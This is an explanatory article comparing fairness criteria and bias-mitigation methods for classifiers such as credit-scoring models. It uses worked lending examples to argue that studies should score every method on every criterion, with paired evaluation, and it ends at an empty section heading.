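# Comparing fairness-aware classifiers across several fairness criteria

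## What are fairness criteria and fairness processors?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. Banks, employers and courts use classifiers that learn from past records to make or support decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, interview an applicant or release a defendant on bail. These classifiers can treat demographic groups unequally even when nobody intends it. In a survey of the field, Pessach and Shmueli (2020) identify several causes. The records may contain the biases of earlier human decisions or leave some people out. Training that minimises total error favours the majority. Features that look harmless can act as proxies for race or sex.

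Researchers in fairness-aware classification measure these inequalities and change classifiers to reduce them. A fairness criterion is a condition on a classifier's decisions, such as equal approval rates for men and women. A fairness processor is a procedure that changes a classifier's training data, training process or outputs to bring it closer to a criterion. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) catalogues 22 processors and cites a count of 21 criteria, most of which derive from three basic ones. Nearly every processor in the catalogue targets a single criterion, so comparing processors requires knowing what the criteria measure as well as what the processors do to a classifier.

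### Four rates and one lender

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in group A and 100 in group B. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, such as age, sex or race. G denotes an applicant's group, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not, and D = 1 if the lender approves the loan. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 50 of these and 10 of the other 40. In group B, 40 would repay, and the lender approves 30 of these and 12 of the other 60.

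Four rates describe how the lender treats a group:

- The selection rate, P(D = 1), is the share of all applicants whom the lender approves.
- The true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1), is the share approved among those who would repay.
- The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the share approved among those who would not.
- The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | D = 1), turns the true positive rate around: it is the share who would repay among those approved.

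| Rate | Group A | Group B | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60/100 = 60.0% | 42/100 = 42.0% | 18.0 |
| True positive rate | 50/60 = 83.3% | 30/40 = 75.0% | 8.3 |
| False positive rate | 10/40 = 25.0% | 12/60 = 20.0% | 5.0 |
| Positive predictive value | 50/60 = 83.3% | 30/42 = 71.4% | 11.9 |

"Positive" here means the favourable decision, though conventions vary. In lending, a false positive is a loan that the customer cannot repay. In criminal justice, the positive prediction is usually that a defendant will reoffend, so a false positive means harsher treatment for someone who would not have reoffended.

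### The criteria

Independence holds when the selection rate is the same in every group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

An observer then cannot infer anything about the group from the decision. Many authors call this demographic parity or statistical parity, and the lender misses it by 18 points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender can satisfy independence by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without malice when data on one group are thin. Second, independence rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. A lender who approved exactly the 100 people who would repay would select 60% of group A and 40% of group B. This 20-point gap is wider than that of the lender in the table.

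Hardt and his co-authors proposed a criterion that a perfect predictor always satisfies. They called it equalized odds, and its other common name is separation:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Separation requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of approval whatever their group, so true positive rates and false positive rates are each equal across groups. Kozodoi and colleagues favour separation for lending because both kinds of mistake hurt the customer. A creditworthy person who is refused loses an opportunity, and a person who gets a loan they cannot repay ends up in debt and finds it harder to get credit later. The weakness of separation, as Pessach and Shmueli note, is that it assumes the recorded outcomes, Y, are representative and free of bias in each group.

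Equal opportunity is the half of separation that concerns people with the good outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in both groups. It sets no requirement for people who would default, so it usually reduces accuracy less than a criterion that covers both. For this lender, the chances of getting a loan among people who would repay differ by 8.3 percentage points between the groups.

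Sufficiency starts from the decision and looks forward to the outcome. For yes-or-no decisions it is common to require equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Many classifiers first produce a score R, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and approve everyone above a cut-off. Sufficiency for the score requires P(Y = 1 | R = r) to be the same in both groups at every value r, which is a stronger demand than sufficiency for decisions. The lender misses sufficiency for decisions by 11.9 percentage points, since approved applicants have an 83% chance of repaying in group A and a 71% chance in group B. Kozodoi and colleagues find sufficiency less suitable for lending. It can hold even when a lender refuses creditworthy members of one group far more often than those of the other. Ordinary training also tends to come close to sufficiency without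 any processor if the model can infer the group from the other features, so imposing it may change little.

When groups have different repayment rates, an imperfect classifier cannot in general meet all of these criteria exactly. The criteria also have several names. Separation, for example, is also called error rate balance and disparate mistreatment. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation".

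### From criterion to metric

Real classifiers almost never meet a fairness criterion exactly. Studies therefore report a metric, a number that measures how far the classifier departs from the criterion, and often allow some slack, meaning a small departure that they tolerate. One criterion can have several metrics. For independence, the difference between the lender's selection rates is 18 percentage points, and their ratio is 42/60, or 0.70. The "80 percent rule" in American disparate impact law uses the ratio. Under it, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, so the lender's ratio is too low.

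Separation involves two gaps, which a study must either report separately or combine. The metric of Kozodoi and colleagues is equivalent to

SP = ½ × |(FPR of B − FPR of A) + (TPR of B − TPR of A)|

where FPR and TPR stand for the false and true positive rates. For the lender this gives ½ × |−5.0 − 8.3|, about 6.7 points. The absolute value surrounds the whole sum, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that group B's false positive rate were 8.3 points above group A's instead of 5 below. The lender would then be refusing more of group B's good risks and accepting more of its bad ones, and SP would be zero.

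Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, calls this quantity the average odds difference and counts a classifier as fair by this measure if the value is within 0.1 of zero. He applies the same tolerance to the differences in true positive rate and selection rate. By these standards, the lender in the table satisfies separation and equal opportunity but not independence. The verdict on the same 200 decisions therefore depends on the criterion, the metric and the tolerance the evaluator chooses.

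### Three points of intervention

Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not work well as a remedy for unfairness, because other features usually encode the group; Hardt and colleagues call these redundant encodings. Fairness processors go further, and researchers group them by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing adjusts the trained model's scores or decisions without changing the model itself. The base model is the ordinary learning algorithm to which a processor applies, such as logistic regression or gradient boosting. Training it without a processor produces the unconstrained model, which serves as the baseline.

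The fairness criterion a processor targets tends to vary with the stage at which it intervenes. In the catalogue of Kozodoi and colleagues, all nine pre-processors target independence, as do 15 of the 22 processors overall, including two that can also target another criterion.

### Pre-processing

Reweighing, which dates from 2009, gives each training example a weight that depends only on its group and its label:

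weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of the data that this combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Suppose the training data are the lender's 200 applicants with their true outcomes. Half are in group B and half would repay, but only 40 are repayers in group B, so each of them gets the weight 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25. A defaulter in group B gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3, about 0.83. In group A, repayers get about 0.83 and defaulters get 1.25. Each group now has a weighted total of 50 repayers and 50 defaulters, and no label or feature has changed. (The worked example in Kozodoi and colleagues gives 0.18/0.12 as 0.9, but the correct weight is 1.5.) If the base model cannot take weights, the analyst can draw a new training set in which examples with high weights appear more often.

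The method targets independence but balances only the labels. The features may still differ between the groups, so a model trained on the balanced data can select one group more often.

The disparate impact remover changes the features. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) starts from the idea that a decision rule cannot disadvantage a group if group membership cannot be predicted from the rule's inputs. The remover takes one numerical feature at a time, finds each person's rank within their group, and replaces their value with the value at that rank in a common distribution. With two groups, the common distribution lies midway between the two original distributions.

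In an invented example from the paper, women's test scores are centred on 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's on 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores are centred on 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. The repair preserves the order within each group, so a model can still prefer stronger candidates to weaker ones. A parameter λ sets how far the values move, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair), because full repair is likely to reduce accuracy. The repair also targets independence, but matching the groups on each feature separately does not guarantee that a combination of features won't reveal a person's group. The lender also has to know a new applicant's group to repair their data.

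Pre-processing is appealing because any base model can use the cleaned data. But according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), pre-processing methods often lack strong theoretical guarantees about how much accuracy the final model will lose.

### In-processing

Training a classifier means searching for the model h with the smallest loss L(h), a measure of its prediction errors. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of bringing fairness into the search. The first adds a constraint, minimising L(h) only among models whose unfairness is at most τ, the slack. The second adds a penalty to the loss, minimising L(h) + λ × Ω(h), where Ω measures unfairness and λ sets its weight relative to error.

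The prejudice remover of Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, uses a penalty. Its measure of unfairness is the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute:

PI = Σ P(d, g) × ln [ P(d, g) / (P(d) × P(g)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of decision d and group g. It is zero when decision and group are unrelated, which is the definition of independence, and it grows as the decision gives more information about the group. For the lender's decisions it is about 0.016. A parameter η multiplies PI in the training objective, and a higher η increases independence but reduces accuracy. In AIF360, a software library of fairness processors, the prejudice remover trains a logistic regression with this extra term, so the processor includes its own base model.

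Adversarial debiasing pits two models against each other. In the design of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, a predictor estimates the outcome while an adversary estimates the group from the predictor's output. Each training step adjusts the adversary to guess the group better. The same step adjusts the predictor to reduce its own error and to increase the adversary's. The update to the predictor's weights W follows the expression

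∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

in which L_P is the predictor's loss, L_A the adversary's, and both gradients are with respect to W. The last term, scaled by the tuning parameter α, pushes the predictor towards outputs that raise the adversary's loss. The middle term removes the part of the predictor's gradient that lies along the adversary's, so that a gain in accuracy never comes from a step that helps the adversary.

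The criterion depends on the adversary's input. If the adversary receives only the prediction, the predictor succeeds when the prediction reveals nothing about the group, which is independence. If the adversary also receives the true label, the prediction must reveal nothing about the group beyond what the label already does, which is separation. Training the adversary only on people with the good outcome gives equal opportunity. Zhang and colleagues used the method to predict income brackets from census data and brought the model to within 1% of separation. They also proved that the method reaches its target if both models converge and the adversary is strong enough, but they acknowledged that the proof's assumptions fail for most neural networks and that convergence is hard to achieve in practice.

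In a small simulation in the same paper, the inputs were the group r, coded 0 or 1, and a measurement u that tended to be higher in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression gave both inputs a weight of 0.7. After debiasing for independence, u had a weight of 0.6 and r a weight of −0.6. The debiased model was using the sensitive attribute r to cancel the information u carried about group membership, and the law may not allow this use of r in some settings.

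Where the prejudice remover builds in one criterion, the meta fair algorithm of Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, takes the criterion as an input. The user names a rate and a bound σ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm minimises loss subject to

(lowest group's rate) / (highest group's rate) ≥ σ

Constraining the selection rate targets independence, constraining the positive predictive value targets sufficiency, and constraining the error rates targets separation. The lender's ratio is 0.70 for the selection rate and 0.86 for the positive predictive value, so with σ = 0.8 a constraint on the selection rate would force a change, but one on the positive predictive value would not. Celis and colleagues obtain their guarantees by reducing problems with these constraints to a family of problems with convex constraints, for which they have an algorithm.

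In-processing needs access to the training data and the training process. In a heavily regulated business such as credit scoring, replacing the model may also require the regulator's approval.

### Post-processing

Reject option classification changes the decisions the model is least certain about. A score near 0.5 gives little indication of whether the applicant would repay. The analyst chooses a value θ between 0.5 and 1 and treats scores from 1 − θ to θ as a critical region. Within this region, members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision and members of the advantaged group do not. With θ = 0.6, an applicant from group B with a score of 0.45 gets the loan and one from group A with 0.55 does not. Decisions outside the region stay the same. The analyst adjusts θ until the chosen metric falls within set limits. Kozodoi and colleagues list both independence and separation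 as possible targets in their catalogue.

The equalized odds processor, which Hardt and colleagues introduced along with the criterion, targets separation. It finds a pair of true and false positive rates that the lender can reach in both groups, and a rule for each group that produces the pair. For the lender's decisions in the table, the rule for group A keeps each approval with a probability of 91% and turns the rest into refusals. The rule for group B keeps every approval and also approves a random 3.4% of the people the lender had refused. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 75.9% and a false positive rate of 22.8%.

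If both kinds of error count equally, no other rule that uses only the original decisions and group membership satisfies separation with fewer expected errors. Errors among the 200 applicants rise from 42 to about 47. The gap in selection rate falls from 18 points to about 10.6, while the gap in positive predictive value grows from 11.9 points to about 14.4.

A lender who has scores as well as decisions needs less randomness. The processor then uses each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off varies. Where the curves cross, the two groups can have the same pair of rates with a different cut-off for each. Elsewhere, at least one group needs two cut-offs, and the lender decides at random for applicants whose scores fall between them. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so it needs one cut-off per group and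 no randomness. In every case, the lender decides using only the applicant's score and group.

Group-wise Platt scaling targets sufficiency. A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the old score S alone. The new score is 1 / (1 + exp(aS + b)), with a and b estimated from the data. Fitting a separate regression for each group brings a score of 0.7 closer to meaning the same thing in both groups, which is sufficiency for scores. Positive predictive values can still differ between the groups. If most approved applicants in group A score around 0.9 and most in group B just clear the cut-off, a larger share of those approved in group A will repay, even though every score is accurate. The study by Kozodoi and colleagues measures sufficiency by positive predictive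 value, so it tests Platt scaling against a condition related to, but different from, the one the method targets.

Post-processing works with any model, including one that the lender bought and cannot retrain. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* says that in-processing typically gives the best balance between accuracy and fairness, and Kozodoi and colleagues warn that post-processing is often less effective and can reduce accuracy substantially. Hardt and colleagues, on the other hand, prove that if the score is the best possible estimate of the outcome given the features and the group, adjusting it afterwards yields the best classifier that satisfies separation. If the score is not ideal, the resulting classifier falls short of that best one by at most a multiple of the score's distance from the ideal score. The two positions are compatible because real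 scores fall short of the ideal by varying amounts, but the proof means that a general ranking of the three points of intervention needs evidence from actual models.

### Who chooses, and what they need to know

In a bank, the people with a say include the risk analysts who build the scoring model and the managers who decide whether to deploy it. Policy-makers outside the bank may also require a certain level of fairness. These groups may want different things. *I think this is fair* (2025) reports a study that let stakeholders pick from eight predefined metrics or define their own.

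Participants most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which requires that a decision stay the same if the person had belonged to another group, followed by a metric of their own (28 times) and equal opportunity (20 times). AI experts, by contrast, often choose group metrics that are easier to implement, such as demographic parity. Many participants also chose different metrics for different features, and ten used three different metrics.

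Practitioners must first decide which criterion fits their goal, then check which processors their circumstances allow. A lender that cannot change its scoring model can only use post-processing. The equalized odds processor, reject option classification and group-wise Platt scaling are unavailable to lenders that may not use group membership when making decisions. The number of sensitive attributes also matters, since American law names nine characteristics that must not influence lending. Kozodoi and colleagues find that only adversarial debiasing and reject option classification can pursue separation for several attributes at once, although Celis and colleagues say their algorithm can also handle several.

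Usually more than one candidate remains. To choose between them, the lender needs to know how much each one narrows the gap the lender cares about, how much it reduces accuracy or profit, and whether it widens another gap, as the equalized odds processor did with positive predictive value in the example. Kozodoi and colleagues found "limited guidance" on this in earlier work, because studies typically assessed a processor only on the criterion it implements.

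## Why can't a study that scores each method on its own criterion say which to pick?

A full comparison can be laid out as a grid with one row for each fairness processor and one column for each fairness criterion. Each cell holds the gap between groups, measured by the column's criterion, that remains after a lender applies the row's processor. A lender who has settled on a criterion needs the whole column to find the processor that leaves the smallest gap at an acceptable cost. In a single-criterion evaluation, researchers score each processor only on the criterion it targets, so a processor with one target has only one filled cell, and processors with different targets have theirs in different columns.

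The empty cells matter because a reader cannot work them out from the filled ones, as an example shows.

### Two grids with the same reported results

The lender from the previous section has 100 applicants in each group, of whom 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. It is considering three processors, one for each basic criterion. Each makes 48 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants, so all three are equally accurate. The lender measures the independence and sufficiency gaps as before. The separation gap is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. All gaps are in percentage points, and bold marks the cells that a single-criterion evaluation would include.

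Grid 1:

| Processor built for | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | **4.0** | 15.0 | 9.9 |
| Separation | 16.0 | **10.0** | 16.1 |
| Sufficiency | 32.0 | 25.0 | **2.6** |

Grid 2:

| Processor built for | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | **4.0** | 6.7 | 17.9 |
| Separation | 16.0 | **10.0** | 16.1 |
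| Sufficiency | 32.0 | 25.0 | **2.6** |

The two grids differ only in the first row. In grid 1, the independence processor approves 42 repayers and 10 defaulters in group A, and 34 repayers and 14 defaulters in group B. In grid 2, it approves 44 repayers and 8 defaulters in group A, and 32 repayers and 16 defaulters in group B. The selection rates are 52% for group A and 48% for group B in both grids, but the gap in true positive rates is 15 percentage points in grid 1 and 6.7 in grid 2.

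A lender who wants separation should therefore pick the separation processor in grid 1 and the independence processor in grid 2. Scoring each processor only on its own criterion would give gaps of 4.0, 10.0 and 2.6 points and 48 errors per processor in both grids, so the lender could not tell which grid applied. Measuring the same three cells more precisely or on more data would not help.

The lender also can't compare the three reported gaps with one another. The smallest is the sufficiency processor's 2.6 points, yet this processor is the worst choice for separation in both grids. The gaps concern different sets of people, so a point in one is not equivalent to a point in another. Converting the gaps to a common unit does not remove the problem. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) express several criteria as mutual information in *MIFair*, but they caution that raw values for different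 criteria are not in general directly comparable.

Their experiments also include a real case where leaving a cell unreported would matter. Their processor adds a penalty to the training objective, as the prejudice remover does, but lets the user choose the criterion. They applied it to Adult, a dataset of 1994 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with eight groups defined by sex, race and relationship status. When they trained a neural network for equal accuracy across the groups, the accuracy gaps fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The gaps in selection rate improved only slightly, and some gaps in true positive rate widened. A study that reported only the accuracy gaps would have made the method look successful, though someone who wanted equal opportunity might have done better with the unconstrained model.

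Rankings can also reverse from one column to the next. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes results for three penalties on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute. HSIC is a general statistical measure of dependence, MMD is a general statistical measure of distance between distributions, and DP is named after demographic parity.

| Penalty | Ratio of selection rates, % (higher is better) | Gap in positive predictive value, points (lower is better) |
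|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 96.2 | 37.3 |
| MMD | 85.8 | 35.2 |
| DP | 81.2 | 27.4 |

The three methods rank in exactly the opposite order on the two measures. Results vary enough between runs that the order of HSIC and MMD on the second measure is uncertain, but the difference between HSIC and DP is larger. Someone who chose HSIC for its selection rates would get the widest gap in positive predictive value.

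### How much of the grid is empty

The catalogue of Kozodoi and colleagues gives an idea of how many cells single-criterion studies leave open. A count of its 22 processors by target gives these totals:

| Criterion | Processors that target it | Processors with no other target | Processors that do not target it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| Separation | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Sufficiency | 4 | 3 | 18 |

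The first column of numbers adds up to 25 because reject option classification can target two criteria and the meta fair algorithm can target all three. The grid has 22 rows and three columns, or 66 cells. Scoring each processor on every criterion it targets and no others would fill 25 cells and leave 41 empty.

Readers who want independence would lose the least, because they would have results for 15 of the 22 processors. Those who want separation would have results for six, none of them a pre-processor, so they could not tell whether reweighing, which is a pre-processor, would serve them nearly as well as a more demanding method. Those who want sufficiency would have results only for the meta fair algorithm and three methods that recalibrate scores after training. This gap is especially awkward because ordinary training often comes close to sufficiency already, so a lender who values it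 may mainly want to know which of the other 18 processors would undo it.

Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that most processors target independence because the other criteria are more recent and because pre-processing can implement it. They consider independence unsuitable in many settings and call for more processors for the other two criteria. New processors would give readers more methods to choose from, but each would also lack scores on the criteria it wasn't designed for. Scoring the existing processors on separation and sufficiency would supply some of the missing scores without requiring new methods.

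The catalogue records what each processor aims at, but little about what researchers measured. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, a survey by Hort and colleagues (2022), found 109 different fairness metrics among 324 publications with experiments, but 45% of the publications used only one metric and the average was two. The share that covered only one criterion is probably higher than 45%, because two metrics can belong to the same criterion.

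Many publications also don't compare their method with any other fairness method. Hort and colleagues found no such comparison in 44% of the publications that proposed pre-processing, 36% of those that proposed in-processing and 31% of those that proposed post-processing. Publications that did make comparisons tended to choose methods of the same type. Of 114 publications with a pre-processing method, only 16 compared it with a post-processing method. A lender deciding between changing the data and changing the decisions would find few studies that tested both.

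Kozodoi and colleagues complain that earlier work offers limited guidance. They point out that even the study closest to their own in lending, by Hardt and his co-authors, examined only one processor and one criterion. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022) argues that because most work focuses on one criterion, practitioners may have to rely on their own judgement in applying one. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) adds that most methods optimise one metric, and that reducing bias on that metric may increase bias on another.

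The complaint is fair as a description of usual practice, but some researchers had tested more combinations of methods and criteria. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) counts four methods and seven notions of fairness in a 2019 benchmark by Friedler and colleagues.

### Three ways to design a study

Researchers can score each method on its own criterion, score all methods on one criterion, or score all methods on all criteria. Each design suits different questions, and a large study can combine them in ways that are easy to misread.

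*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of in-processing methods, uses the first design in its main figure, but with several methods per criterion. The figure plots predictive performance against fairness. Five methods appear only in the panels for independence: the prejudice remover, HSIC, adversarial debiasing, a penalty on the gap in selection rates, and LAFTR, which learns a version of the data that hides group membership. Two other penalties, DiffEodd and DiffEopp, appear only in the panels for the criteria they target, separation and equal opportunity respectively.

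The five independence methods share a column in the figure, so readers can compare them. Han and colleagues conclude that HSIC achieves the best trade-off "overall", but the figure's evidence for HSIC comes entirely from measures of independence. A reader who wants separation cannot tell from the figure whether HSIC would do better or worse than DiffEodd.

The appendix gives some of the missing results for one dataset, Adult. It plots the five independence methods on ten fairness metrics, including measures of separation, equal opportunity and sufficiency. But it leaves out DiffEodd and DiffEopp, the two methods built for error rates, so the separation results still lack the most obvious candidates. Readers can't fill that gap from the main figure, because it pools several datasets and expresses each result relative to the unconstrained model, while the appendix gives the original values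 for Adult alone.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, scored every method on one criterion, separation, measured as the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two racial groups. They trained 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks from US census data. Learned fair representations, a pre-processor built for independence, could reduce the separation gap, but with a large loss of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt concluded that anyone who wants equal error rates should take the most accurate unconstrained model and set a separate threshold for each group.

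Because the study scores all its methods on the same criterion, separation, it can support a recommendation of this kind, at least among the methods and tasks it includes. It doesn't show how the methods compare on other criteria. The poor result for learned fair representations on separation is no evidence that the method is a poor choice for independence. A score on separation also doesn't show how the group thresholds affect positive predictive values. Cruz and Hardt stay within these limits. They address people who already want to equalise error rates and take no position on whether anyone should.

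Scoring all methods on all criteria serves readers with different goals. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 17 methods and four fairness metrics on eight tasks. *FairRF* (2026) shows that the best method can depend on the fairness metric. Reweighing with logistic regression did best on performance combined with the difference in selection rates. A different method, applied to random forests, did best with the average odds difference, and no method clearly won on equal opportunity. Because the two winners used different base models, the results do not show how much of the change is due to the bias mitigation methods themselves. Paired evaluation addresses this by testing every method with the same data splits and base models.

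The full design also lets a lender check for side effects. In grid 2, the independence processor is best for separation, but it leaves a gap of 17.9 points in positive predictive value, the largest in that column. A lender that also cares about sufficiency might prefer the separation processor, whose two gaps are 10.0 and 16.1 points. The lender can make this comparison only if the study scores each method on every criterion.

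### The case for testing a method on its own criterion

Single-criterion studies are useful because they directly test whether a method does what its designer claims. If a method is meant to reduce the separation gap, the researcher can measure that gap with and without it. If the method fails this test, its effects on other criteria hardly matter. Such tests can also reveal where a method is weak. Monnier and colleagues found that their penalty worked less well for equal opportunity than for independence. Equal opportunity uses only people with the good outcome, who make up about a quarter of the Adult dataset, so some small groups had too few examples for reliable estimates.

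It may also be unfair to judge a method on a criterion it was not designed to optimise. Defrance and colleagues point out that a method able to optimise a criterion will probably have an advantage over one that cannot, and they conclude that methods can be compared only on the criteria they share. This sometimes limits what researchers can compare. For example, *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) tests several criteria, but two of the rival methods can be trained only for independence.

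Monnier and colleagues raise a similar objection about metrics, arguing that scoring rivals within one framework would systematically favour that framework. Their own comparison bears them out. They tested their method against another independence method, based on kernel density estimation, on Adult. Their method minimises mutual information, while the rival minimises the summed differences between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. At the strongest setting they report, each method won on its own measure:

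| Method | Mutual information (lower is better) | Summed differences (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIFair | 0.0045 | 0.191 | 78.8% |
| Kernel density method | 0.0054 | 0.081 | 60.2% |

About three quarters of the people in the Adult dataset have the lower income, so predicting the lower income for everyone would be more accurate than the kernel density method was at this setting.

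These arguments hold when the question is whether a method does what it was built to do. If a method was built for independence, a poor score on separation does not refute its inventor's claims. The arguments matter much less to a lender choosing a method, who wants a small gap whatever the inventor intended. The lender needs to know how much better, if at all, methods built for separation score on separation with data like the lender's own. In grid 2, they score no better than other methods.

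Despite their warning, Defrance and colleagues evaluate ten methods on seven notions of fairness, so that practitioners can choose the notion that fits their task and then the method that performs best on it.

The defence also assumes that each method has one clear criterion. Kozodoi and colleagues list adversarial debiasing under separation, while Han and colleagues group it with the independence methods, because its target depends on which inputs the adversary receives. Han and colleagues also plot LAFTR on independence, but Defrance and colleagues, who use the same software for it, list it as able to enforce equal error rates or equal accuracy. If a study scored each method on only one criterion, the researcher's choice of label would determine which result readers see.

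The defence does justify some care in filling the grid. If a method can pursue several criteria, as the meta fair algorithm can, researchers should train it separately for each column, because its separation score after training for independence is little evidence of how well it could do if trained for separation. If a method cannot pursue a column's criterion, they can still report its score and mark it as off target. An off-target method may score well because of some feature of the dataset, and nothing in its training keeps the gap small when the data change, so a lender who picks one for its good score has more reason to check that the result holds for new applicants.

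## How is a comparison across methods and criteria designed?

A full grid helps a lender only if its cells are comparable. A processor may show a smaller gap than its rivals only because it had cleaner data, an easier test set or better settings. Han and colleagues collected the accuracy figures that five earlier papers reported on two popular datasets. The figures ranged from about 68% to 85% on Adult and from about 69% to 78% on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants. Han and colleagues attribute these ranges to differences in how the data were prepared and split. The papers also tested different methods, which probably explains some of the variation, and a reader who built a grid from their figures could not separate the two causes. A paired evaluation avoids this problem by running every method under the same conditions and comparing results only within matched pairs.

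### From raw data to matched differences

The researcher first makes the data choices that all methods must share: which people and features to include, how to handle missing values, which attribute defines the groups, and which outcome counts as favourable. According to *FairPrep* (2019), a framework for testing fairness processors, how researchers clean the data can change how well a processor works.

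The researcher then splits the data into a training set and a test set, trains the unconstrained model, and applies every processor to the same split and the same base model. The researcher scores each model's decisions on the test set for every fairness criterion and for utility, which is how well the model performs its intended task, measured for example by accuracy or profit. Finally, the researcher subtracts the unconstrained model's score from the processor's score within each matched pair and averages the differences.

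The credit-scoring study by Kozodoi and colleagues follows most of this procedure on a large scale. It covers seven datasets with between 1,000 and 307,511 applicants, and compares applicants under 25 with older ones. The researchers use 60% of each dataset for training and 40% for testing. They divide the training set into five parts, or folds, and train five times, leaving out a different fold each time. The post-processors learn their adjustments from the left-out fold, so they use scores for people the model was not trained on.

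Two pre-processors, three post-processors and the unconstrained model each run with four base models: logistic regression, a neural network, random forest and gradient boosting. That makes 7 × 5 × 4 = 140 results per method. The three in-processors use their own models, so each has only 7 × 5 = 35 results and no exact unconstrained counterpart. In total, the study scores 945 sets of decisions, not counting any models trained during tuning.

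The models in this study also approve nearly the same share of applicants within each dataset, such as about 55.4% for every method on the UK data. This makes the methods easier to compare because the size of a fairness gap depends on the cut-off. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, moved the cut-off of a logistic regression on Adult from 0.01 to 0.99. Several fairness metrics fluctuated considerably, especially in the middle of the range. The ranking of two methods could therefore change with their cut-offs, even if the models stayed the same.

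To find out whether repairing the training data worked, a researcher has to score the decisions of a model trained on the repaired data. Oldfield and his co-authors instead scored the processed data before any model had learned from it. On the Adult dataset, reweighing raised the ratio of the groups' favourable-outcome rates from 0.36 to 1, as its weights guarantee. The disparate impact remover left the ratio at 0.36, and Oldfield and his co-authors suggest that its changes are not enough on their own. But the remover changes the features and not the labels, so it could not have changed a ratio computed from the labels.

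Their results also show why a comparison needs a measure of utility. Learned fair representations achieved a perfect ratio on German Credit by labelling all 1,000 applicants as good risks.

### Why pairing helps

Some test sets make every model look less fair. If a split happens to put many hard-to-predict members of one group into the test set, the unconstrained model and the processor will probably both show wide gaps. Subtracting one from the other cancels the part they share. For two scores A and B,

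Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when A and B tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a researcher measures the separation gap, in percentage points, on five splits:

| Split | Unconstrained model (A) | With processor (B) | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
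| 4 | 21 | 17 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Mean | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Variance | 22.5 | 19.0 | 1.0 |

The covariance is 20.25, so the variance of the difference is 22.5 + 19.0 − 40.5 = 1.0. If the researcher had tested the processor on five other splits, the covariance would have been zero and the variance 41.5. If we treat the splits as independent for the moment, the standard error of the average improvement is √(41.5/5) = 2.9 points without pairing and √(1.0/5) = 0.45 points with it. An improvement of 3 points could easily be due to chance in the unpaired design but is hard to explain by chance in the paired one.

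Pairing removes only the variation that the two scores share, so researchers also need to repeat the training to account for randomness that affects each model separately, such as the starting weights of a neural network.

The statistical test also has to use the pairs. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) describes a common set-up with ten random splits, 70% of the data for training, and a Mann-Whitney U test at the 5% level. This test treats the two sets of results as unrelated, so it ignores the pairing if both methods ran on the same splits. The difference in the table is not significant under this test, although the processor narrowed the gap every time. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits paired runs better because it uses the difference within each pair, but it needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level.

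### What each method is tuned for

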